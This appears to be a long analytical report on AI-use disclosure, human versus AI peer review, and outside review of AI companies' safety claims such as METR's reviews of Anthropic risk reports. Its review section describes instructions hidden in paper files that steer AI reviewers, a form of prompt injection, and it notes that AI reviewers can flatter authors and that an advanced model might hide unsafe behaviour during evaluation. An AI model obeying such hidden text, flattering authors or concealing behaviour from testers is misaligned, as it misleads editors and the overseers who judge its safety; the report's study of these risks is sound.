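The best evidence on disclosure comes from computer science conferences, many of which require authors to state how they used AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading conferences. Most of these policies borrowed closely from the rules of four professional societies. Those rules had barely changed since 2023, and none gave specific guidance on what details a disclosure should contain.

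Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 researchers about 21 research tasks. The researchers thought disclosing AI use mattered most when people had little involvement, and for tasks such as generating artificial data or proposing hypotheses. They thought it mattered least for help with titles, references and the structure of a paper. But in the 13,867 disclosure statements that Mohapatra and Pruthi analysed from two conferences, authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code. The surveyed researchers also expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work. Authors did not do so in 98% of the statements at one conference and 77% at the other, the machine learning conference ICLR.

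A vague rule can fail even when it is compulsory. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes serving on the committee that chose papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference. Its disclosure rule had so many loopholes that Kretschmer calls it "effectively useless". Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and few of those who followed it gave enough detail to help a referee. Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to demand detailed statements. The essay opens with one, which lists the tasks for which Kretschmer used an OpenAI model, such as checking facts and finding legal precedents, and states that a human wrote all the text.

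Authors may also worry that disclosing AI use will count against them. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, using 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. They changed only the statement about AI use and had six AI models review the versions, producing 23,652 reviews. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings. When the statement credited AI with the entire paper, all six models gave lower ratings on average. Three of them also gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said an AI agent had run the experiments and drafted the paper, even though it added that the authors had reviewed each step.

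Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer makes all the decisions and only one paper discloses that an agent did much of the work. Where the penalty was significant, disclosing this raised an otherwise accepted paper's risk of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points. Real conferences use several reviewers, most of them human, and the researchers know of no similar experiment on people.

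The papers were otherwise identical, so differences in quality can't explain the penalty. In the statements about AI help and AI agents, the authors took responsibility for the content, but the statement that AI had written everything didn't include this. Part of the penalty may have arisen because nobody had vouched for the paper.

Making disclosure compulsory seems to have had some effect. ICLR required every paper for 2027 to include a section on AI use. Most of the 160 sections that Leysen and colleagues read included a sentence taking responsibility, compared with fewer than a quarter of the previous year's statements. The sentence is easy to copy, so it doesn't prove that anyone checked the paper.

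A university researcher may want to understate how much an AI system did, but a company that sells AI, such as OpenAI, has a commercial reason to overstate it. A paper that credits the model with everything advertises the model, and the company can publish it without any conference's approval. Even an honest disclosure can work as an advertisement. AGMAI urges companies not to use mathematical results as marketing, but it also asks them to name the model beside every result. Readers of a company's disclosure should therefore look most closely at the items that are bad for sales, such as human help, failures and cost.

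### Who answers for a paper that AI wrote

AGMAI's members write that a mathematical paper's authors traditionally understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The Leiden working group wants to keep that rule for work done with AI, and holds that human authors alone remain responsible for a paper's correctness and citations, whatever software they used. OpenAI departed from this tradition in September when it listed only "OpenAI" as the author of its Navier–Stokes paper.

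A named author gives readers someone to ask when they can't follow a step or when they recognize an idea from their own work. A person whose reputation depends on a paper also has a strong reason to read it before releasing it. Kretschmer describes a SODA submission whose authors admitted that they had never read it. AI had written all of it. They wanted to see whether it would get past the referees, and they planned to train their system on the referees' comments. The conference did not show reviewers the authors' names, so failure would have done them little harm.

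A company can take some responsibility without naming anyone, as OpenAI did in October when it withdrew its three faulty manuscripts. But if none of its staff understands a proof, the company can't explain it to a mathematician who wants to use it.

Requiring each paper to have a named person who understands it would have stopped most of the October release. If a specialist needed one week for each manuscript, 722 manuscripts would take almost 14 years of work. AGMAI's answer is to let companies publish results that nobody understands yet, if they document the results and help pay for the work of understanding them. This gets useful results out sooner but leaves readers with hundreds of papers for which no individual is answerable.

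Companies could reduce that problem by naming people responsible for narrower duties. One employee could be responsible for the count of attempts and failures, another for the literature search, and a third for ensuring that the Lean statements match the original problems. None of them would have to understand all 722 proofs, and readers who found a mistake would know whom to ask.

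## How reliable and how fast human and AI reviewers are

Outside review before release is worth demanding only if reviewers catch mistakes and there are enough reviewers to do the work. Researchers have measured both, mostly at computer science conferences, which judge thousands of papers at once and sometimes run experiments on their own reviewers. Researchers have also tested AI reviewers, which are much faster and cheaper than human ones.

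### Whether two committees agree

In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, randomly divided their reviewers into two committees, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Both committees independently reviewed the same 170 of that year's 1,678 submissions, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee did. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

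NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with about 880 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees accepted 206 and 195 of them and reached opposite decisions on 23.0%. Both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. If they had chosen papers at random at the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on only about 35%. Among the papers that one committee accepted, the other again rejected about half.

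The committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 for special presentation at the conference and the other 25, with only three in common. Some of the other disagreements were close calls, and if those count as agreement, the committees disagreed on 16.0% of papers.

These experiments suggest that reviewers are unreliable at picking out the most important work. They are less relevant to whether reviewers can tell a sound proof from a faulty one, because a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions rejects many papers that have no errors.

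In a newer study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, a second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the points that the first had raised. The low overlap may be partly deliberate, since editors often choose referees with different expertise. But a company that consults one outside expert will probably miss most of what a second would have said.

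### What human reviewers miss

Planting a mistake in a paper tests reviewers more directly, because the experimenters know what the reviewers should find. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one of 79 human reviews at a major machine learning conference identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. This result comes from a single experiment and depends heavily on how visible the flaw was and how much time the reviewers had.

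Auditors can also look for real mistakes in papers that have already passed review. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 034* that an audit of 110 published economics and political science articles found substantive coding errors in 26 (24%). Yet 85% of the articles were computationally reproducible, meaning that rerunning the code produced the published numbers. About 17 articles failed that test, so at least nine of the 26 with errors passed it.

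The audit measures how many errors the referees missed, not how many they caught before publication. Most referees could not have found these errors by reading the manuscript, because the errors were in the code. A company that wants outsiders to check an experiment would therefore need to give them the code and pay for the time it takes to read it.

That reading is becoming more urgent as AI writes more of the code. *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026), a World Bank blog post, reports a self-selected survey in which 39% of economists said they used coding agents more than once a week. The World Bank team has released instructions that let an AI agent run more than 60 checks on research code. The agent can read the code but not change it, and it sorts its findings by severity for a person to review.

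### More papers than reviewers

AI conferences have grown much faster than anyone can train reviewers. The information scientist Nitin Verma writes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about double the previous year's number. Its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people. The table adds figures from Kim, Deng and colleagues for two other conferences, ICML (machine learning) and CHI (how people use computers).

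| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | About 15,000 for 2025 | Nearly 29,000 for 2026 | About double |
| ICML | 6,538 for 2023 | 24,661 for 2026 | 277% |
| CHI | 3,182 for 2023 | 6,730 for 2026 | 112% |
| STOC | About 800 for 2026 | 1,665 for 2027 | About double |

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 submissions on its public list in November 2026. Its programme committee had already introduced experimental limits for the 2027 conference. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. A referee can watch the video in minutes and learn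 whether at least one author understands the paper, though it doesn't prove that a theorem is right.

Conferences have coped partly by requiring authors to review. At ICML 2026, 17,310 people wrote 90,822 reviews in the main track, or about five each. Verma notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing, nearly always without pay. Scalene (2026), a newsletter about peer review, points to further evidence that paid reviewers work faster and write better reviews.

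Journals face the same pressure. Submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 42% with no matching rise in editors or reviewers, according to Scalene. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article about this problem at business journals, argues that a journal with a fixed number of reviewers must either let authors wait longer or lower its standards. Delays also grow faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, the average delay is proportional to 1/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of reviewers' time in use. When *u* rises from 80% to 95%, the delay quadruples.

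### How long it would take to read 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release included 722 manuscripts. If two specialists read each one and each reading took 40 hours, outside review would take 722 × 2 × 40 = 57,760 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 29 years of work for one person.

The 40 hours is an assumption. A short paper in the reader's own field might take ten hours, while the 199-page paper related to the Riemann hypothesis could take well over 100. The table varies this number and also shows the work needed for only the 420 or so manuscripts without a Lean proof. All the figures are based on two readers.

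| Hours per reading | All 722 manuscripts | About 420 without a Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14,440 hours (7 years) | 8,400 hours (4 years) |
| 40 | 57,760 hours (29 years) | 33,600 hours (17 years) |
| 100 | 144,400 hours (72 years) | 84,000 hours (42 years) |

If 300 mathematicians each spent one day a week on this, they could finish the 57,760 hours of work in about 24 weeks. At an assumed fee of $150 an hour, the company would pay about $8.7 million. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars on computing for its Navier–Stokes proof alone, so it could probably afford this.

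Finding the right 300 people would be harder. Perhaps a dozen mathematicians in the world could judge a particular paper quickly, and some of them would be needed for several other papers. They would also have to put aside their own research and the papers journals had already sent them to review. Checking only a random sample of 40 manuscripts, with one reader each, would take 1,600 hours, which is less than one person's working year.

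### An AI review for every paper

Conferences are trying AI reviewers mainly because they are short of human ones. In the largest trial, at AAAI's 2026 conference, all 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code and search the web, and it criticized and revised its own draft. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers.

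The system produced all the reviews in less than 24 hours, for less than a dollar a paper. At that price, one AI review of every manuscript in OpenAI's October release would cost less than $722, although long proofs might cost more to review.

Authors and committee members then rated the human and AI reviews in a survey that drew 5,834 responses. They preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was in identifying technical errors, where AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors of their own and focused more on minor issues.

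Among the committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

A survey of this kind measures how useful people find a review, not whether the review is accurate. Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from AI. The length of the reviews may also have swayed them. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier NeurIPS experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. AAAI's respondents did complain, however, that the AI reviews were too long.

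### AI against well-paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University, compared AI with much stronger human reviewers. The study used 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026, and AI reviews of the same 124 papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on draft papers before journal submission. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

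Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, first with the same instructions as the human experts and no other tools, then with instructions written for an AI system and web search, which it used about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then judged which review in each pair was better without knowing who had written them. Before seeing the reviews, it decided which topics were relevant to each paper so that it would not, for example, judge comments on figures in a paper that had none. Former journal editors also judged a sample of the pairs.

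The AI reviews beat the human reviews by wide margins on every criterion King and Worthington measured. The AI reviews contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. King and Worthington had expected AI to win only some of the time. To test whether the AI judge simply preferred AI's writing style, they also had the human reviews rewritten in that style.

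This is the best evidence that AI reviewers can now do part of the job better than people. But rapidPeer asks reviewers for constructive advice, not a verdict on whether a paper is fit to publish. A review can give better advice on many points and still miss an error that invalidates the paper. King and Worthington also did not measure whether following the AI's advice led to better papers.

Other comparisons have been less one-sided. King and Worthington mention a study of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

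In the study of *Nature*-family papers, the scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three criteria, compared with 48.2% of those from the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. But Kim, Yoon and colleagues told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, while human reviews averaged 8.8. If a typical human did as well as the best-rated one, the human would make about four good criticisms per paper and GPT-5.2 about two and a half. The scientists also found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews that were absent from the human reviews. For example, the AI reviewers often did not know the customs of a small subfield or lost track of material spread over several files.

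### Human reviewers who use AI

ICML tested a different arrangement in 2026, in which all the reviewers were people but some could use AI. The stricter of two policies banned reviewers from using language models. The looser one let them use a model to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Among papers whose authors would accept either policy, the organizers randomly moved 1,686 to the stricter one and left 15,191 under the looser one.

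The choice of policy barely affected the outcome. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the stricter policy and 26.5% under the looser one, and average scores were nearly identical. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer, and the committee members who supervised the reviewers rated these reviews very slightly higher.

The comparison of the two policies doesn't show that AI reviews are as good as human ones, because neither policy let AI do the reviewing and many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% under the looser policy admitted a use that it prohibited. Kim, Deng and colleagues also ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classed 52% of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, and 37% under the looser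 policy. Pangram makes mistakes, and it may flag a review that a person wrote and a model polished.

Companies that promise human review should expect the same problem. A busy professor who agrees to read a manuscript may paste it into a chatbot and send back the result. If the company wants a person's own judgment, it should ask which tools the reviewer used and talk to the reviewer about the hard steps.

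### 357 planted errors

In November 2026, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues published *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the most detailed test of AI reviewers so far. They made three copies each of 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, and planted 357 errors in the copies. Each copy generally contained one error in mathematics, one in numbers, one in a citation and one general error, such as a contradiction between sections. Subtle errors included a result that differed in the second decimal place between the abstract and the main text. Blatant ones included percentages that added up to more than 100.

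They then gave the papers to 12 AI reviewers. Six were single language models from three companies. Each model worked from either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. The table shows the percentage of errors each model found.

| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
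|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

With the short request, the best and worst models were about 50 percentage points apart in both fields. If a company announced that an AI reviewer had found no errors in its paper, that would therefore mean very little unless readers knew which model the company had used and what instructions it had given.

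Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with software that checks calculations. It found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. Even a reviewer with a 70% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, will find every error in a paper with four errors only about 24% of the time.

Citation errors were hardest to catch in astrophysics. Skepthical, which had to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 47% of them there, and no other system caught more than 27%. One of the others, Claude Code, could also have downloaded the papers but never did. Missing citation errors matters for company research, given the complaints about credit that followed OpenAI's results in August.

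On clean copies of the papers, most systems raised false objections less than 10% of the time. Their objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. An author would have to spend time refuting each false objection.

The study has no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have found more. AI models also decided which errors each reviewer had caught, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper. The detection rates are probably already out of date, since newer models should do better, but the finding that they depend on the model and its instructions may hold for longer.

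Most of these errors were visible on the page. Omissions can be harder to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted errors in ten psychology papers, but the models found the first set so easily that the test was useless. To make it harder, the researchers had to delete important passages as well as alter others. A company that wanted to mislead readers about an experiment would probably also leave things out, such as the runs that failed.

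### Changing the verdict without changing the paper

A reviewer's verdict should depend on the paper, but an AI model's verdict can also depend on the prompt. Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim, writing for the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, asked four AI models to judge 200 published papers, then added one sentence saying that the authors had already revised the manuscript once. Torres reports that the overall acceptance rate rose from 4% to 18%. Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate rose from 15.5% to 68.5%. If the overall rate is a simple average of the four, the other three models hardly changed and rejected nearly everything both times.

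Those three models were much too strict, since journals had published all 200 papers. Verma found the opposite problem when he gave six OpenAI models 137 papers submitted to a language technology conference in 2017. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers and the other two accepted about two-thirds, but the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. These were older models, and Verma did not give them a target acceptance rate. Even so, someone who wants a favourable AI review can try different models until one gives it.

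Averaging several AI reviewers' scores may not improve reliability much. *Research Analysis*, a study of three AI reviewers' scores on a six-point scale, found gaps of three points or more on 49% of papers. One reviewer's scores averaged 2.3 and another's averaged 4.2. The combined ranking was close to the higher-scoring reviewer's own ranking because its scores dominated the averages. Some AI reviewers also mark papers down for disclosing that an AI agent did most of the work.

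Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers by hiding instructions in a paper. ICML showed that this works when it used the method to catch reviewers who broke its ban on AI. The organizers hid instructions in the files of papers under the ban, telling any language model that read them to include two particular phrases in its answer. They caught 398 reviewers who were also authors and rejected 497 of their submissions as a penalty.

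A dishonest author could use the same trick to hide an instruction to praise the paper, but it would not always work. The organizers' phrases appeared in only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, while 22.5% of reviewers admitted using AI. Some of those reviewers may never have uploaded the paper, and some models may have ignored the hidden text. Conferences can also search files for hidden text before review. The problem isn't confined to ICML; Ananya (2026) reported on it in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, published by *Science News* in July.

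### Errors, importance and responsibility

AI reviewers are best at finding errors that someone can confirm. In Stanford's *Exploring AI's growing role in scientific peer review*, the computer scientist James Zou gives the example of a number in a table that does not match the text. An author can check this in a minute. So AI reviewers are useful even when they are often wrong, as long as a person checks their findings.

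Checking AI criticisms takes fairly little time. The scientists in the *Nature* study took an average of 9.5 minutes to rate each one. At that rate, checking five AI criticisms of each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take about 570 hours, or 1% of the time needed for two full human readings. Objections to a proof would probably take longer to check than comments on an experiment. Checking the criticisms also would not uncover any error that the AI had missed.

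AI reviewers are worse at judging whether a result is important than at checking whether it is correct. The most common complaint in the written comments on AAAI's trial was that the AI was poor at assessing novelty, significance and impact. Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 faults in papers from the previous year's conference. Their system caught 76% of the faults in correctness but only 45% of the faults in significance. Zou says that AI models can flatter authors when making subjective judgments.

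But humans also have a poor record of judging importance. In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees agreed on only three of their top papers. A company that asks two experts whether its theorem is a breakthrough should expect them to disagree, and it would be more honest to publish both opinions than to quote only the more favorable one. Experts can still give reasons that other specialists can argue with.

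Someone also has to be accountable for a review's verdict. ICML made reviewers fully responsible for everything in their reviews, including anything an AI tool had made up, and some reviewers who broke its rules had their own papers rejected. An AI model has no career or reputation to lose. Le Guellec and Kim argue that a reviewer who asks for a new experiment must be accountable for that request, because the authors may spend months on it, and that a language model can't be accountable.

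This is a good argument for keeping a person in charge, but it does not rule out AI reviewers. An editor can rely on an AI review and take responsibility for the decision, much as an engineer signs off on a computer's calculation. Human referees are not always very accountable either. Most are anonymous, and one who approves a faulty paper usually faces no consequences. The nine mathematicians who checked OpenAI's proof in May took on more responsibility than most referees because they signed their names.

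### When the company built the reviewer

An AI company can sensibly improve a draft by having its own model review it, and it can give the model unpublished data and failed experiments without risking a leak. Singh and colleagues cite a test on economics tasks in which AI agents got 79% of results right at first and 97% when they could run and revise their own code.

An AI review that a company runs on its own research is not independent, because the company picks the model, writes its instructions, decides what it may see and chooses whether to publish its findings. Since one sentence can quadruple an acceptance rate, the company could get a better verdict just by rewording the instructions. It could also run the review 20 times and quote the most favourable result, and readers would have no way of knowing.

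*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 software engineers and managers, 47% of whom said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, so the figure should be read with some caution. Only 14% of respondents said their organizations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

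Even if a company is honest, a model that makes a mistake in a proof may make the same mistake when it checks the proof. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors will get past both of them, but if they miss the same errors, 30% will. By one measure in the *Nature* study, the criticisms of different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time and those of different human reviewers only 3%. The AI reviewers came from three different companies, so even a competitor's model may miss the same errors.

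It would help if someone outside the company ran the review. That person could choose the model, write the instructions before seeing the paper, and publish every result. King and Worthington took a similar precaution when they used an OpenAI model to judge reviews written by an Anthropic model. AAAI was less careful. Its system ran on an OpenAI model, and OpenAI donated the computing. Any OpenAI employee who submitted a paper would have received a review from their employer's product, though human reviewers also read every paper and made the decisions.

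An outsider who avoids OpenAI's models when reviewing OpenAI's work will probably use Anthropic's or Google's, and both companies compete with OpenAI. The benchmark of 357 errors included two models that anyone can download and run without relying on those companies, but neither found more than 3% of the errors. Both are small, and a larger open model would probably do better. For now, an outsider who wants a capable AI reviewer has to get it from a company with a stake in the result, or use several reviewers and have a person compare what they find.

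## Outside review of companies' safety research

People who review a company's safety research depend on the company for access to evidence as well as for AI tools. The company owns the model, holds the test results and decides who may see its internal records. Unlike a published proof, a risk report is hard for an outsider to check properly unless the company grants access.

### How a safety claim differs from a theorem

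Unlike a theorem, a safety claim can go out of date, because it covers one model with particular safeguards at a particular time. The company also uses the claim to justify selling the model, so if the claim is wrong, millions of people may be using the model before anyone finds out. By comparison, an error in one of OpenAI's October proofs may waste a few weeks of a mathematician's work.

Keivan Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points to two more differences. Most AI research shows that a system can do something and reports how well it does on average. Safety research has to show that a system won't do something, even in rare cases or when a user is trying to make it. Tests are weak evidence of that. Suppose a company makes a dangerous request 1,000 times and the model refuses every time. By a standard statistical rule, the true failure rate could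 still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million such requests. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, but Navaie notes that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation.

Outside reviewers often can't repeat a company's experiments. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it asked outside assessors to review its methods instead of repeating the experiment, because few organizations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and skills.

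The company also gains from a reassuring answer, since it earns nothing from a model it judges too dangerous to release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. These incentives can affect the result even if nobody lies. For example, staff might word a survey question so that the reassuring answer is the easy one to give.

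### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the danger that AI could automate research, including AI research, and so speed up the development of weapons or still more powerful AI. Anthropic concluded that the risk of this leading to catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. Most of the company's tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

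METR, the non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this section. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from internal monitoring. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that their responses were one of the main inputs for ruling the danger in or out, and one heading described the abilities in question as ones "that we don't expect to see".

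Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) called this a significant issue. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it published two reviews, one of the original report and one that allowed for the correction.

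METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with Anthropic that the risk was very low but finds the company's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied partly on its own tests and partly on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from those months of use was not available before the model's release. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, so a review before release might have ended differently.

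The review covered one section of one report and took 52 days, which is slow by the standards of an AI company. Anthropic shared the materials on March 6, and METR sent a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and the finished reviews on April 27. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but METR could then tell readers that it had done so. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. It used neither power, although the review criticized its main evidence.

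### Who may review and what they may publish

METR had worked with Anthropic in this way before. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned the danger of models taking harmful actions on their own, METR read drafts with and without redactions. Anthropic asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate, which readers of the public version could not judge. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 in March, again from an unredacted copy.

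Anthropic has since written a fuller procedure into its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version that took effect on July 8, reviewers must have experience of testing for dangerous abilities and a reason to be candid. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, dating or living with anyone at the company. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions Anthropic needs for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They must keep confidential information secret, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

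These terms give a reviewer considerable freedom on paper, but Anthropic has to use the procedure only under two conditions. The report must cover a model that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, and the redactions must prevent an outside researcher from judging the report's conclusions. Anthropic's executives, directors and trustees decide whether both conditions are met. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. That suggests it had not reached the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

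The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also ask for a review. Anthropic (2026) gave it that power on April 29, along with the power to approve the reviewers. The trust did not ask for a review of the August report. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should at least ask for one next time.

Even a compulsory review can come after release. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before sharing it with the board and the trust, and outside reviewers may receive it up to a week later. The company says it will try to move the review earlier. It publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

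In October, Anthropic went further than its policy required, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, and the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). METR had said in its spring review that it wanted the veto removed.

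Three weeks later, METR published the first results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might have read the evidence differently.

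Anthropic had more formal power over METR's spring review than over the November one, yet the public saw less of the evidence in November. This is probably because METR now sees much more sensitive material, so Anthropic has more to redact. In the spring, METR saw mainly what Anthropic chose to send.

OpenAI's published terms give the company more control. Contract excerpts it released in November 2025 require testers to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI says it reviews the work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. The contract also treats everything a tester learns from an unreleased model as confidential until the model is released. If a tester found a serious danger and OpenAI cancelled the release, the tester could not publish the finding without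 permission.

The review changed little in the one case where METR has described an edit in detail. METR (2025) reported that OpenAI asked it to delete a reference to an early draft of the gpt-oss safety paper because the company considers drafts confidential. The deletion didn't change METR's conclusions, but it removed information about how OpenAI had followed up on METR's recommendations, which some readers would have wanted to know.

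OpenAI signed newer agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, on November 16, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The published contract excerpts predate these agreements, so the new assessors may have different rights.

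METR has also covered several companies in one report, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control over the public report. The table compares this arrangement with the others.

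| METR's work | What the company could do before publication | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Review of OpenAI's gpt-oss methods, October 2025 | Approve or refuse the text | Had one reference removed |
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report, May 2026 | Redact, or veto the whole review | Neither |
| Report on four companies, 2026 | Withhold non-public evidence | Withheld nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
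| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### A proposed code for safety claims

Each of these arrangements was negotiated between one company and its reviewers. In July 2026, Navaie, of Lancaster University, proposed a common set of eight principles for universities as well as companies. Under these principles, researchers should release their plans, code and data, report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest. They should claim no more than the evidence supports and have at least one independent team try to break any major safety claim. They should keep data and models in a form that others can find and reuse, and publish critics' reports next to the paper. They should also keep an up-to-date list of what they don't know.

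The paper is less consistent about its eighth principle. One part describes it as separating speculation from fact and looking for bias, while the scoring guide describes it as stating which decisions a result can support. The second version is more useful for a risk report because it would make a company write down what should change its mind.

Navaie does not expect companies to publish everything. There are four levels of disclosure:

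- L0: everything needed to check the result is public, as far as the law allows.
- L1: the material is public, but the researchers redact dangerous or sensitive details and record why.
- L2: the researchers share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders.
- L3: the researchers announce now that they are withholding something, explain why, and release it when the risk has fallen.

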